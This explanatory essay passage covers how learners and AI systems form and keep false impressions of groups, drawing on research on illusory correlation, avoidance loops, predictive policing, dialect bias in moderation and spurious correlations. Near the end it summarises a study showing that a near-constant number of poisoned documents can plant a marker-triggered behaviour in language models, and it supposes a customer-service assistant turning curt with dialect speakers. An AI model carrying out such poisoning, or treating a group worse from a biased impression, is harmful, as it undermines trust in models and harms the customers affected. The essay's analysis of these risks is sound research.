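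The direct test of attention was less decisive. Sherman and colleagues showed people two behaviours side by side, too briefly to read both properly, and measured how quickly they spotted an X that appeared next to one. People spotted the X faster beside the rare trait for group B (916 milliseconds against 993) and beside the common trait for group A (910 against 976). The theory requires this pattern, but the statistical evidence for it was borderline.

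Newer work by Woitzel and Alves suggests that the order in which people meet groups also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Our Cognitive Bias Toward Novel, Negative Information* describes their five studies, which had 2,615 participants. In one, 601 people met three species of aliens, six members at a time. Half of each species had a good trait and half had a bad one. For some participants, the species shared the same good traits but had different bad ones. The later these participants met a species, the less they liked it and the more of its members they remembered as bad. When the species differed in their good traits instead, people liked the later species more. People therefore judge a new group more harshly when its bad traits are new to them and its good traits are familiar. Woitzel and Alves think this is usually the case outside the laboratory.

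Bad traits were as common as good ones in these studies, so neither the rarity of bad behaviour nor errors that pull estimates towards 50% can explain the result. Woitzel and Alves also found that it made no difference whether a species had 6 members or 12. That doesn't refute Fiedler, because his explanation gives no reason for group size to matter when the true share of bad traits is already 50%.

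### How much of the illusion is rational?

Costello and Watts defend the participants' harsher judgement of group B, because they think people who know nothing beyond the sample should start from a flat prior. The estimated share of good acts then follows Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of good acts and two to the total before dividing. This gives 19/28, or 67.9%, for group A and 10/15, or 66.7%, for group B. Both estimates move from the observed 69% towards 50%, but group B's moves further because it has less data.

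Laplace's rule can give different estimates for two groups that behave the same, even from a representative sample. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a majority and the rest to a minority, and that a quarter of each group does some rare thing. The most likely sample of 20 people contains 16 from the majority, 4 of whom do it, and 4 from the minority, 1 of whom does. The rule gives an estimated rate of 5/18, or 28%, for the majority and 2/6, or 33%, for the minority.

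It also fits Risen and colleagues' finding that people can form a strong association after seeing one member of a small group do one unusual thing. After a single bad act and with no other information, Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance that the next act will be bad. With the phone company's Beta(1, 19) prior, the estimate is below 10%.

The argument's weakness is that the rule gives a gap of only 1.2 percentage points between the groups, while the participants' gap was 10. Costello and Watts suggest that people apply something like Laplace's rule to the examples they still remember. But even when their simulated participants forgot 80% of the statements at random, the gap grew to only 4 points.

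| Share of good behaviour | Group A | Group B | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the statements | 69.2% | 69.2% | 0 |
| As participants judged it | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Laplace's rule | 67.9% | 66.7% | 1.2 |
| Laplace's rule after forgetting 80% | 64% | 60% | 4 |
| Partial pooling towards the overall average | 69.2% | 69.2% | 0 |

The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on the flat prior. Across all 39 statements, 69.2% of behaviour was good. A learner who pulled both groups' estimates towards that figure, instead of towards 50%, would see no difference between them, however few statements there were about group B. The participants had enough information to do this. So a flat prior may be reasonable for someone judging each group in isolation, but it is harder to defend for someone who has just read about both.

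Bott, Kellen and Klauer (2021), in *Normative accounts of illusory correlations*, reject the argument from Laplace's rule on both empirical and theoretical grounds. They propose a different rational model, in which a Bayesian learner uses the overall frequencies of groups and behaviours, and report that it reproduces the main patterns in published studies. Both sides therefore agree that the illusion could come from sound reasoning with poor information, but they disagree about what that information is. Costello and Watts, who don't defend lasting prejudice, think a rational person who knows that small samples distort judgement should seek out more members of the minority than they would meet by chance.

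### What happens with more experience

If the illusion comes from having too little data, it should fade as the data accumulate. Murphy and colleagues (2011) tested this in two experiments that tracked people's judgements of two invented groups during training. The illusion was absent at first, emerged after a moderate amount of experience, then shrank and disappeared. They concluded that the illusion reflects incomplete learning.

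Laplace's rule produces a curve of the same shape when the number of statements varies but the proportions stay as they were in Hamilton and Gifford's experiment. Before the first statement, the estimate is 50% for both groups, so there is no gap. The gap peaks at about 3 percentage points when group B has one or two statements, falls to 1.2 points at 13 statements, and is under 0.2 points at 130. Hamilton and Gifford's explanation accounts less well for the fading, because bad acts by group B remain the rarest combination however long the training lasts.

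Fading also limits what these experiments can show about grudges. The participants had to keep receiving balanced information about both groups, but outside the laboratory, people who have had a bad encounter can avoid the next one.

### Surgeons, freelancers and new hires

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Costello and Watts cite a meta-analysis by Pettigrew and Tropp of 515 studies, 94% of which found less prejudice among people who had more contact with the group. We would expect this if small samples cause prejudice. But prejudiced people also avoid contact, and contact may reduce prejudice by leading to friendship, not only by enlarging the sample.

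Medical referrals are a closer parallel to the phone company's three abusive customers, because a patient's death is a rare, bad event and women are a minority of surgeons. In *Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market*, Sarsons (2017) used American Medicare records to examine how doctors changed their referrals after a surgeon's patient died. Referrals to women fell more sharply than referrals to men, and they rose less after a good outcome. After a bad experience with one woman, doctors also became less likely to refer patients to other women in the same specialty, but Sarsons found no such spillover among men.

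The spillover is the part that resembles a group-level aversion, since the other women had nothing to do with the death. The women may have had different patients or performed different operations, so that a death was stronger evidence about the surgeon's skill. Billing records can't rule this out entirely, because referring doctors know things that aren't in them. Doctors may also have seen fewer women operate and been less sure how good they were. A rational doctor would then react more strongly to a woman's success as well as her failure, but the stronger reaction to success did not appear. It would fit better if doctors expected less of women from the start, or readily put men's failures down to bad luck. In either case, the death would have activated an existing prejudice as well as creating a new one.

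In *Learning to Hire?*, Leung (2018) found that employers in an online market for contract work became more likely to hire from a country after a good experience with a freelancer from there, and less likely after a bad one. A fixed preference for certain nationalities would not by itself explain changes that depend on how an employer's last job went. The study is stronger evidence that employers generalised from individual freelancers to their countries than that they were wrong to do so. They may have been learning something true, for example about language skills or the difficulty of working across time zones, and an employer's next project may have called for different workers.

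In an experiment reported in *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024), participants acted as employers and learned about groups of workers by hiring them. Bad early experiences with a group made them less willing to hire from it later. This drop in hiring doesn't prove that they reasoned badly, because some reaction is reasonable when an employer has seen only a few workers and a bad hire is expensive. But an employer who stops hiring from a group no longer learns about it.

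### What a machine could have in common with people

Some of these explanations are about arithmetic, so they hold for any learner. A program that starts every new group at 50% and updates by Laplace's rule will show the small-sample gap, even though it forgets nothing and gives everyone equal attention. A program that adds up good and bad outcomes without dividing by the number of encounters will rate larger groups higher, as in Smith's explanation. A learner that receives only overall totals, not a record of which group did what, cannot distinguish a real link from a pseudocontingency, but it would make the mistake only if it also tended to associate rare groups with rare behavior.

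Kruschke expressed attention theory as a simple neural network in which "attention" is a set of numbers that controls how much each feature counts. The network reproduces the inverse base-rate effect, so the effect doesn't require a human mind. But it does require a learner that assigns credit to features in a particular way, and not every network does. So if a language model responds to Hamilton and Gifford's task much as people do, researchers can't assume that the cause is similar.

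Hamilton and Gifford's explanation depends most on human psychology. A database stores an insult and a thank-you in the same way, and neither is more vivid unless a designer gives bad memories extra weight. A complete log of interactions also doesn't have the limits that matter when people's working memory is busy or they guess to fill gaps in recall. But if a system keeps only a short summary of its past conversations, its memory depends on which encounters the summary leaves out.

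## How do a learner's own choices keep a wrong impression alive?

A learner's choices about whom to deal with and watch affect what evidence it collects, so it can keep a bad impression of a harmless group. If a few bad encounters lead it to avoid the group, it collects little new evidence, and the impression stays. If it instead watches the group more closely, it records bad behaviour that it would otherwise have missed, and the growing record makes the impression look correct.

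### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the avoidance problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on a stove lid again, even a cold one. They used the effect to explain why people and organisations avoid risk and resist change, which others usually attribute to temperament or culture. The effect arises because a learner that overrates something will try it again and discover the mistake, while a learner that underrates something avoids it and so doesn't correct the mistake.

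A simple scoring rule shows how often this can happen. Suppose a learner keeps a score for a group, starting at zero. It adds 1 for a good encounter, subtracts 1 for a bad one, and avoids the group for good once the score is below zero. Only 10% of encounters with the group are bad, the same as with everyone else. Let r be the probability that the score ever falls to one below its starting level. Either the first encounter is bad, which has probability 0.1, or it is good and the score must later fall by one twice, which has probability r². So

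r = 0.1 + 0.9r².

This equation has two solutions, 1/9 and 1. The smaller one applies, because the score rises on average. The learner therefore ends up avoiding a harmless group with probability 1/9, or about 11%.

Most of these learners give up after the first encounter, which is bad for 10% of all learners. If they carried on, they would need only 1.25 more encounters on average to bring the score back to zero. The opposite mistake doesn't last. If 90% of a group's encounters were bad, a lucky start might keep the learner coming back for a while, but its score would be certain to fall below zero.

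The risk grows quickly if bad encounters count for more than good ones, as they often do when people judge each other. If a share b of encounters is bad and each bad one subtracts k points, the probability of permanent avoidance is

k × b / (1 − b),

or 100% if the formula gives more than 1. With k = 3 and 10% bad encounters, it is 1/3. A single bad encounter among the first three is then enough to end contact.

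| Points lost for a bad encounter | 5% of encounters bad | 10% of encounters bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 11% |
| 3 | 16% | 33% |
| 5 | 26% | 56% |
| 9 | 47% | 100% |

A slightly positive starting score makes the learner much less likely to avoid the group. If the score starts at 2 instead of zero, and good and bad encounters count equally, the learner avoids the group only if the score falls by three, which has probability (1/9)³, or about 1 in 700. The starting score works like the imagined interactions in the phone company's prior. Exploration, which means occasionally choosing the disliked group to learn about it, would also help.

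### Less contact instead of none

Few learners cut off contact completely. A company that has had bad luck with one university's graduates may hire fewer of them but still hire some. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) proves that the bias persists even when the learner only reduces contact.

In his example, a learner draws two payoffs from an option whose payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the two payoffs average more than zero, the learner draws ten more. If they average less, it draws only one more. It then averages all the payoffs it has drawn. Across many learners, the mean of these final averages is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below zero.

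Learners can average their payoffs correctly and still end up with a negative bias. Suppose payoffs average zero in the long run, and a learner takes ten more samples after a good start but only one more after a bad start. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more bring the average down to about 0.17 (2/12). If the first two average −1, one more brings it up only to about −0.67 (−2/3). Bad first impressions therefore keep more of their weight than good ones. The bias is five times as large if the payoffs vary five times as much, and it fades as the learner collects more data. The same result holds for any distribution of payoffs, as long as a better first impression leads to a larger second sample.

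A Bayesian learner, which takes the sample size into account, does better but can still keep a wrong impression. Averaged over many such learners, the estimates are right. But in Denrell's simulations, between 53% and 58% of the learners still ended with an estimate below the true overall average, depending on how noisy the payoffs were. These learners had smaller samples, so their estimates were less extreme, and a minority of well-informed learners with estimates above the average balanced them out. If many companies each ran their own assistant, most of the assistants could slightly underrate a group even though their estimates were correct on average.

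### Experiments on avoidance

In five studies, Allidina and Cunningham (*Avoidance Begets Avoidance*, 2021) found that bad early interactions with some members of a group led people to avoid the whole group. When participants could learn about someone only by approaching, avoidance left them without the information that might have changed their minds. Avoiding the group early on also made later avoidance more likely, even in models that accounted for everything a participant had experienced. There was some initial evidence that this habit could strengthen without any change in what participants said they believed.

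The pattern also appears with real groups. *When contact goes wrong* (Meleady and Forder, 2019) reports that people in Britain with negative experiences of contact with European immigrants were more prejudiced against them and more inclined to avoid them. Because a survey like this cannot show whether the negative contact came first, Meleady and Forder followed it with two experiments in a different setting. There, a bad encounter with a member of another group increased avoidance, but one with a member of the participant's own group did not.

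People can also neglect a group that has never treated them badly because they had a good start with another. Bai and colleagues showed this first with a simulated learner that chose among four groups that each helped 90% of the time. The learner used *Thompson sampling*, a standard method for balancing exploration against reward. It kept a beta distribution for each group, starting from the flat Beta(1, 1). Before each choice, it drew a random value from each distribution and picked the group with the highest draw.

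After one success with a group, the learner's estimate for that group rises from 50% to 67%, and after two it reaches 75%. The other groups stay at 50%, so the learner is likely to return to the one it knows. Over 40 rounds, simulated learners that chose their groups concentrated on one and rated it above the rest, while learners that met the groups at random did not. When the groups really differed, with success rates from 10% to 90%, Thompson sampling found the best one and estimated most of the rates well. The false impressions are a side effect of a method that is good at earning rewards.

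Two experiments with 2,404 people tested the same idea. Participants visited the fictional Toma City, where they had 40 chances to get help from a member of one of four invented groups and earned a cent each time they succeeded. In the first experiment, 55 participants chose freely among groups that all helped 90% of the time. On average, they went to their favourite group 22 times and their least favourite 5 times. They estimated the success rates of these two groups at 86% and 42%, a gap of 44 percentage points. Another 45 participants, whom the program sent to the four groups equally often, gave estimates of 93% and 76%, a gap of 17 points.

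The second experiment, with about 500 people in each condition, found a smaller effect. The gap was 32 points with free choice and 22 without. Other participants made no choices and only watched a replay of someone else's encounters in the original order, and their gap was 35 points. The lopsided evidence was enough to mislead them, even though they had avoided nobody. By the same reasoning, a new assistant trained on an old one's logs could pick up its false impression. The hiring game that Wu and colleagues gave to language models has a similar structure.

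In Toma City, a failure meant only that the participant earned nothing. *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) examined whether it matters if the bad outcome is a loss. Participants drew balls from two bags with the same mix of colours. The first 16 draws included 12 from one bag and 4 from the other, to create a false preference like those in the pseudocontingency experiments. When the outcomes were a gain or nothing, the preference did not last among the 300 participants. When they were a loss or nothing, it persisted in people's choices and estimates. Vanlooy and colleagues suggest that people who escape a loss readily credit their own choice, although the other bag might have been just as safe.

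The result with losses is closer to a grudge than anything in Toma City. The result with gains is harder to reconcile with Bai and colleagues' finding that false impressions lasted when people could only win. The studies differed in several ways, including the number of options and the frequency of rewards, which was at most 75% in one study and 90% in the other.

The frequency of good outcomes seems to matter. In an earlier experiment by Harris and colleagues, which used gains and losses together, people kept a false preference when 75% of outcomes were good, but when only 25% were good, they switched between the options and corrected it. A learner that is doing well has little reason to try other options. At the phone company, 95% of interactions are civil, so an assistant that could choose its customers would do well without ever returning to the group it had misjudged, and it might never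 correct its mistake.

### Ignoring the feature that matters

The trap does not require chance. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) had 101 people play a beekeeper. The bees varied in four features, including pattern (stripes or spots) and wings (single or double). Bees with one particular combination of two of the four features always stung, which cost the player 10 cents, and all other bees gave honey worth 2 cents. A quarter of the 16 varieties were dangerous.

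In a game about harvesting beehives, some players found out what a hive contained only if they tried to harvest it, while others also learned about the hives they had avoided. In a later test, the first group made the right choice 71.5% of the time and the second 81.5%. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the gap, because the first group was also more likely to follow a rule about a single feature. Such a rule matched 83% of their choices, against 74% of the second group's. They might avoid every striped bee, for example, when only striped bees with double wings were dangerous. A player who does this never meets the friendly striped bees and so never finds out that the wings matter.

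In computer simulations of the task, the learner fell into the trap only when it both concentrated on a few features and had to approach a hive to learn about it. A simulated learner that received the same amount of feedback about randomly selected hives avoided the trap, so the harm came from which evidence was missing rather than how much.

The phone company's assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose that dialect speakers are hostile only during network outages, because outages in their region last longer. Dialect and outage together then predict hostility. If the assistant took account of the dialect but ignored the outage, it would also avoid dialect speakers on ordinary days, and so would never learn that they are usually polite.

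Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence for the hot stove effect is. Denrell describes the experimental support as good, while Rich and Gureckis say the simplest version, with a single uncertain option, is surprisingly difficult to produce in the laboratory. Their players took more risks at the start if harvesting was the only way to learn. People apparently see some value in learning about an option, which a simple rule like the score above leaves out.

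### Looking harder and finding more

Unlike employers, police patrols go where they expect the worst. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) examined what happens when software decides where to send them. PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments, had published an algorithm that predicts the next day's crime from the type, place and time of earlier recorded crimes. Lum and Isaac applied it to drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California.

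Two areas with largely non-white and low-income residents already had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, but estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. By choosing which neighbourhoods got extra patrols, the algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were about the same.

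So far, biased records have only produced biased forecasts. A loop also requires the extra patrols to change the records. Lum and Isaac simulated this by adding 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent police, then feeding the new records back into the algorithm. Its forecasts for the targeted areas rose further and further above those for other areas. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows that a loop can arise but provides little evidence of how strong it would be in a real city.

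Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people do not always take drugs where they live. Lum replies in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback loop doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use. Even a representative set of records would become unrepresentative if police found additional crime wherever the algorithm sent them.

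*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, provides some evidence on the other side. It reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles that found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between algorithmic patrols and ordinary police practice. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm. Because the control was ordinary practice, the trial cannot settle whether both relied on the same skewed records.

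### Why the count runs away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback mathematically with an imaginary urn. One police officer covers two districts, A and B, and the urn contains balls marked with those letters. Each day, someone draws a ball, returns it, and sends the officer to the district it names. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball with the same letter. The share of A balls is the system's current estimate of the share of crime that happens in A.

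If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of A balls should settle at 50%, but it can settle at any value. The long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of A and B balls. If, by chance, the first records show three incidents in district A and one in district B, the urn starts with three A balls and one B ball, and district A will get 75% of the patrols on average, however long the process runs.

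The result is worse if the rates differ at all. With crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, A should get about 48% of the patrols, but its share shrinks towards zero. B gains balls slightly faster, so the officer goes there more often and finds still more crime.

The error is counting incidents without dividing by the number of visits. When a learner adds up offences this way, extra attention makes a bad first impression worse, whereas it tends to correct the impression when the learner takes averages. Denrell's proof also covers learners that look harder at whatever started badly. If the learner in his example drew ten more payoffs after a bad start and only one more after a good start, the bias would change from −0.141 to +0.141.

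Residents' reports reduce the problem, because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues used figures for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents. Based on estimated rates of drug use, the busier area should get 56.7% of the patrols the two share. If only crimes that officers discover are counted, it ends up with all the patrols. If residents' reports are also counted, with equal weight, and are accurate, the formula gives it about 60%.

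Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the incidents the officer finds. If the officer goes to district A on 90% of days and district B on the rest, the system discards 90% of the incidents found in A and 10% of those found in B. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to either district, 100 days produce about nine incidents in A and one in B. After the discards, about 0.9 remain for each, which matches their equal crime rates. Survey statisticians get the same effect by giving less weight to people they were more likely to sample. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the input to PredPol's algorithm this way, its forecasts varied a good deal from run to run, but around the correct ratio instead of drifting away from it.

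The correction assumes that an officer who visits a district finds crime at its true rate. If officers record minor offences in one district and overlook them in the other, the filtered data will reproduce that difference.

### A detector that makes more mistakes about one group

Many online services use software to detect abusive messages, which can also make more mistakes with one group than another. Suppose 1% of customers' messages to the phone company are hostile, both in standard English and in dialect. A detector catches 90% of the hostile messages in each, but it also flags 5% of the harmless messages in standard English and 10% of those in dialect.

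| Per 10,000 messages | Standard English | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 100 |
| Hostile and flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless but flagged | 495 | 990 |
| Total flagged | 585 (5.9%) | 1,080 (10.8%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 8% |

The company's records make dialect speakers look almost twice as hostile as other customers, although the real rates are equal. A flag on a dialect message is weaker evidence of hostility than a flag on a standard one. More data would not help, because a million messages would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Partial pooling would not help either, because with 10,000 messages the phone company's Beta(1, 19) prior has almost no influence and the estimate for dialect speakers stays at 10.8%.

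If the company knew the detector's error rates for each variety of English, it could recover the truth:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

This is (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5) for standard English and (10.8 − 10) / (90 − 10) for dialect, both of which equal 1%. To know the error rates, however, people would have to read a sample of messages from each group, including some that the detector did not flag.

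Checking one group more often can make it look worse even if the detector is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose the detector flags 5% of all harmless messages and its errors are independent. A customer who sends only harmless messages has about a 10% chance of at least one flag if the company checks two messages, and a 40% chance if it checks ten. If the company responds to the first reports by checking more messages from dialect speakers, and then counts how many customers have ever had a flag, the difference between the groups will grow even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

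### Dialect errors in real detectors

The figures in the example are invented, but the dialect problem is real. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the research, which begins with two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found bias in the same direction with all five. Some of the error came from the people who labelled the training data. When Sap and colleagues told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, they called fewer of the African American English tweets offensive.

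*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports a similar figure from a more recent test of toxic-bert, a widely used open model. The model's average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. These are ratios of average scores, not of false alarms, and some of the difference could come from swearing, a problem that Harvey and colleagues found in the tweets used for other dialect studies.

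The HateCheck test suite, which Sabadin and colleagues also discuss, contains harmless sentences in which people use a reclaimed slur about their own group. Four systems classified only about 18% to 40% of these sentences correctly, but they classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, so swearing doesn't explain all the errors. The systems' training data probably contained plenty of friendly profanity and very little friendly use of slurs.

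Newer and more capable systems have not solved the problem. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, tested five open systems in eleven languages, including two current models built for moderation. The systems were worse than a native speaker at telling harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages widened. One system wrongly flagged harmless messages most often in the same language in which it most often missed harmful ones. A group can therefore appear in the records too often as an offender and too rarely as a victim.

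The errors also depend on which product a company buys. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups and found that the systems scored identical content markedly differently, especially for certain groups. If the phone company changed its supplier, a group's recorded hostility could jump suddenly, and an analyst who didn't know about the change might conclude that the group had become ruder.

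Filters of this kind also affect what future models learn. According to research that Haq and Saldías cite, automatic quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from training data, and the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections. When a filter wrongly flags the dialect, developers train the next model on text with little of it, so that model has fewer harmless examples that could correct a wrong impression.

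### Assistants that withdraw and assistants that monitor

None of these studies tested a customer-service assistant in either feedback loop. The experiments on avoidance used human participants or simple simulated learners, and the results on runaway policing come from mathematics and simulation. Applying these findings to assistants is an inference that depends on what the assistant does after a bad encounter.

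The phone company's assistant doesn't choose who writes to it, but it might still avoid dialect speakers by ending their conversations early, passing them to a human colleague, or giving them two-line answers. Dialect speakers keep arriving, so the hot stove effect applies only if this avoidance cuts off the evidence that would correct the assistant's mistake. Passing customers to a colleague does this if the assistant never learns how the conversation ended. Short answers do it in part, because the assistant never sees how those customers would have reacted to a full answer.

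Curt answers can also create new evidence against the group. Suppose that 5% of customers leave the lowest rating after a full answer and 20% do so after a curt one, whatever their dialect. Once the assistant becomes curt with dialect speakers, 20% of them will leave the lowest rating. If the system attributes those ratings to the customers rather than to its own replies, its low estimate of the group will predict them very well.

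Scrutiny can keep a wrong impression alive in an assistant that monitors people, for example by flagging abusive messages, giving customers a risk score or deciding which chats a supervisor reads. Such a system keeps collecting data about the suspected group, so the problem is not a lack of evidence. The warning sign is that the total number of recorded incidents rises with the number of checks while the rate per check stays the same. If the detector is worse at reading the group's dialect, the rate per check will be too high from the start, and only an independent review of the messages would reveal the error.

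A company can easily run a system that scrutinizes a group more closely alongside one that avoids it. If the monitoring software flags dialect speakers twice as often as other customers, and the assistant reads those flags before deciding how much effort to make, the assistant starts with a bad impression of dialect speakers and makes less effort with them. It then cuts short the polite conversations that would have contradicted the flags.

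## Can a neural network learn a false rule from a handful of examples?

A feedback loop starts from a bad impression, which a neural network can learn from very few examples. A neural network is a model that passes its input through layers of weighted sums, and language models are neural networks. The clearest evidence comes from image experiments, where one to three marked examples among tens of thousands changed a network's predictions. However, no training example in those experiments contradicted the false rule, whereas a real group also has friendly members who would contradict a bad impression of it.

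### Why training uses any feature that helps

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data without causing it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each weight in whichever direction lowers the model's error. It doesn't check for causes, so any feature that helps lower the error gains influence.

Suppose the phone company trains a very simple model to predict whether a conversation will turn hostile. The model has one weight for each feature of the customer's first message, such as the dialect or the word "outage". It adds up the weights of the features that are present and converts the sum into a probability. After each conversation, training changes the weight of every feature that was present:

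change in weight = learning rate × (outcome − prediction).

The outcome is 1 for a hostile conversation and 0 for a civil one, and the learning rate sets the size of the steps. If the prediction starts at 5%, the learning rate is 0.5 and the other weights stay fixed, three hostile conversations raise the prediction for the next dialect speaker to 17%, which happens to equal the partial-pooling estimate for the same three conversations. But developers often train on the same data several times, and each further pass over these conversations would move the prediction closer to 100%.

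Civil conversations in the dialect lower the weight again, but in smaller steps, because the model already predicted civility. It takes about 30 of them to undo the three hostile ones. Even a million civil conversations in standard English would leave the dialect's weight unchanged, because it changes only when the dialect is present. A feature can therefore be extremely rare in the data and still have a strong effect.

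Real networks share weights between features, so other conversations have some effect on what the network has learned about the dialect. Networks also rely on some features more than their predictive value justifies. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls whatever makes this more likely a feature's "availability". Networks sometimes use an available feature over a more accurate one, and this bias is stronger in deeper networks. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds that a misleading feature is easier to learn when it agrees with the right answer more often. A feature that appears in three training examples and agrees with the answer every time is perfectly reliable in the training data.

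### One marked image in 60,000

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, measured how few examples a network needs to learn a false rule. They used three standard collections of small images. The collections of handwritten digits and items of clothing have 60,000 training images each, and the collection of animals and vehicles has 50,000. In each collection, they chose a target class, such as the digit zero, and added a meaningless pattern to between 0 and 5,000 of its training images.

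The researchers tried seven patterns. Three were small marks, three were random noise over the whole image, ranging from faint to strong, and the last resembled the digit 1 and was placed over images of zeros. They trained networks on the altered data, then tested them on new images with the same pattern added.

Their measure, the *spurious score*, is the share of test images for which

P(target class | image with pattern) − P(target class | image without pattern) > ε.

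Here ε is one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for the ten digits. If a network gives a picture of a seven a 1% probability of being a zero, and 15% once the pattern is added, the picture counts towards the score.

With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly between zero and three marked images in all six tested combinations of collection and target class. In some cases, a single marked image out of 60,000 was enough. Patterns spread over the whole image generally had more effect than small marks, and the more a pattern changed the image, the more strongly the networks learned it. Networks trained on the animals and vehicles learned the patterns even though the training procedure kept shifting the images. Larger networks were not consistently more susceptible.

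The score measures changes in probability, and a rise of 11 percentage points may not change the network's answer. When Yang and colleagues measured wrong answers on marked images, the extra errors began at roughly 10 to 100 marked examples. In a customer-service assistant, a small change in probability would make a curt reply slightly more likely, while extra errors would make the service noticeably worse. Accuracy on unmarked images hardly changed in any of the experiments. It stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% for the digits, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have noticed nothing.

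Artificial patterns might be unusually easy to learn, so Yang and colleagues also used photographs with natural backgrounds. These showed sixty kinds of object in six settings, such as autumn, grass and water. The researchers removed every training photograph with a particular setting, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. If the only autumn photographs show aeroplanes, a network may mistake a bear among autumn leaves for an aeroplane. Ten such photographs significantly increased this kind of error in five of nine trials, so the effect also occurs with natural features, but less reliably than with strong noise.

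Yang and colleagues describe a case, taken from earlier work by Leino and Fredrikson, that is closer to a judgement about people. A face-recognition system's training data included a photograph of Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, against a pink background. The system then gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to anyone photographed against pink. It had learned to use the background as evidence of identity, even though the background was unrelated to who the person was.

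### Which remedies worked

Two of the remedies Yang and colleagues tried weakened the false rule without much loss of accuracy, though neither removed it completely. *Weight decay* penalises large weights, so a weight stays large only if enough examples support it. *Input noise* adds random variation to every training image, which makes a particular pattern harder to pick out. With suitable settings, both lowered the spurious score and improved accuracy on marked images.

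Gradient clipping, which limits how far the weights can move in one step, reduced the effect only when it also reduced accuracy. This makes sense if the false rule builds up over many small steps, which clipping would barely affect. Two methods for making a trained network forget chosen examples also failed.

The paper explains the results with a simplified linear model. In this model, the pattern's effect rises steeply as soon as there are any marked examples, rather than in proportion to their number. The rise is especially steep if the pattern is strong and always looks the same. Input noise works by making the pattern less consistent. The paper doesn't claim that the mathematics carries over to neural networks, but the model's predictions about weight decay and noise matched the experiments.

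### Counts and shares in large language models

These image networks are tiny by today's standards, but a few documents can also change how a large language model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights) on text that included a small number of documents linking a rare marker to an unusual behaviour. About the same number of documents was enough to teach every model the link, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The number needed was also roughly constant in fine-tuning. Further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the link in at least some cases.

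So the absolute number of unusual documents can matter more than their share of the data. As in the simple model of hostile conversations, this may be because ordinary text doesn't contain the marker, so adding more of it does little to weaken the link. But there were still well over three unusual documents, and somebody had designed them to teach one consistent lesson. Three angry customers would differ in what they wrote and in how the assistant replied.

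*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three exposures to a text did affect a language model. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 short texts, most of them odd, and trained other language models on one text at a time, mixed in with ordinary training data. One text claimed that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model also began to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

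Sun and colleagues measured this spread by dividing the word's probability after training by its probability before, averaged over prompts on the same theme. The best predictor of spread was how surprising the word had been in its original text. If the model had given it a probability below about 1 in 1,000, the word tended to spread to other answers; otherwise it hardly spread. This held for versions of PaLM 2, Gemma (2 billion parameters) and Llama (7 billion). In one PaLM 2 model, the pattern was already clear after three presentations of a text, one every 20 training steps. Each step used eight examples, so the odd text made up about 1 in 160 training examples.

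A phone company's three abusive conversations would be a much smaller share of its data, and they would not be three copies of the same text. The effect was also weaker for less related subjects. A text about a colour changed answers about other colours far more than answers about countries or jobs. Even so, the result suggests why a rare event might have a large influence. An assistant that is nearly always patient gives a curt reply a very low probability, so training on a transcript with one might change it more. Sun and colleagues studied single words, and it has not yet been shown that low probability has the same effect on tone.

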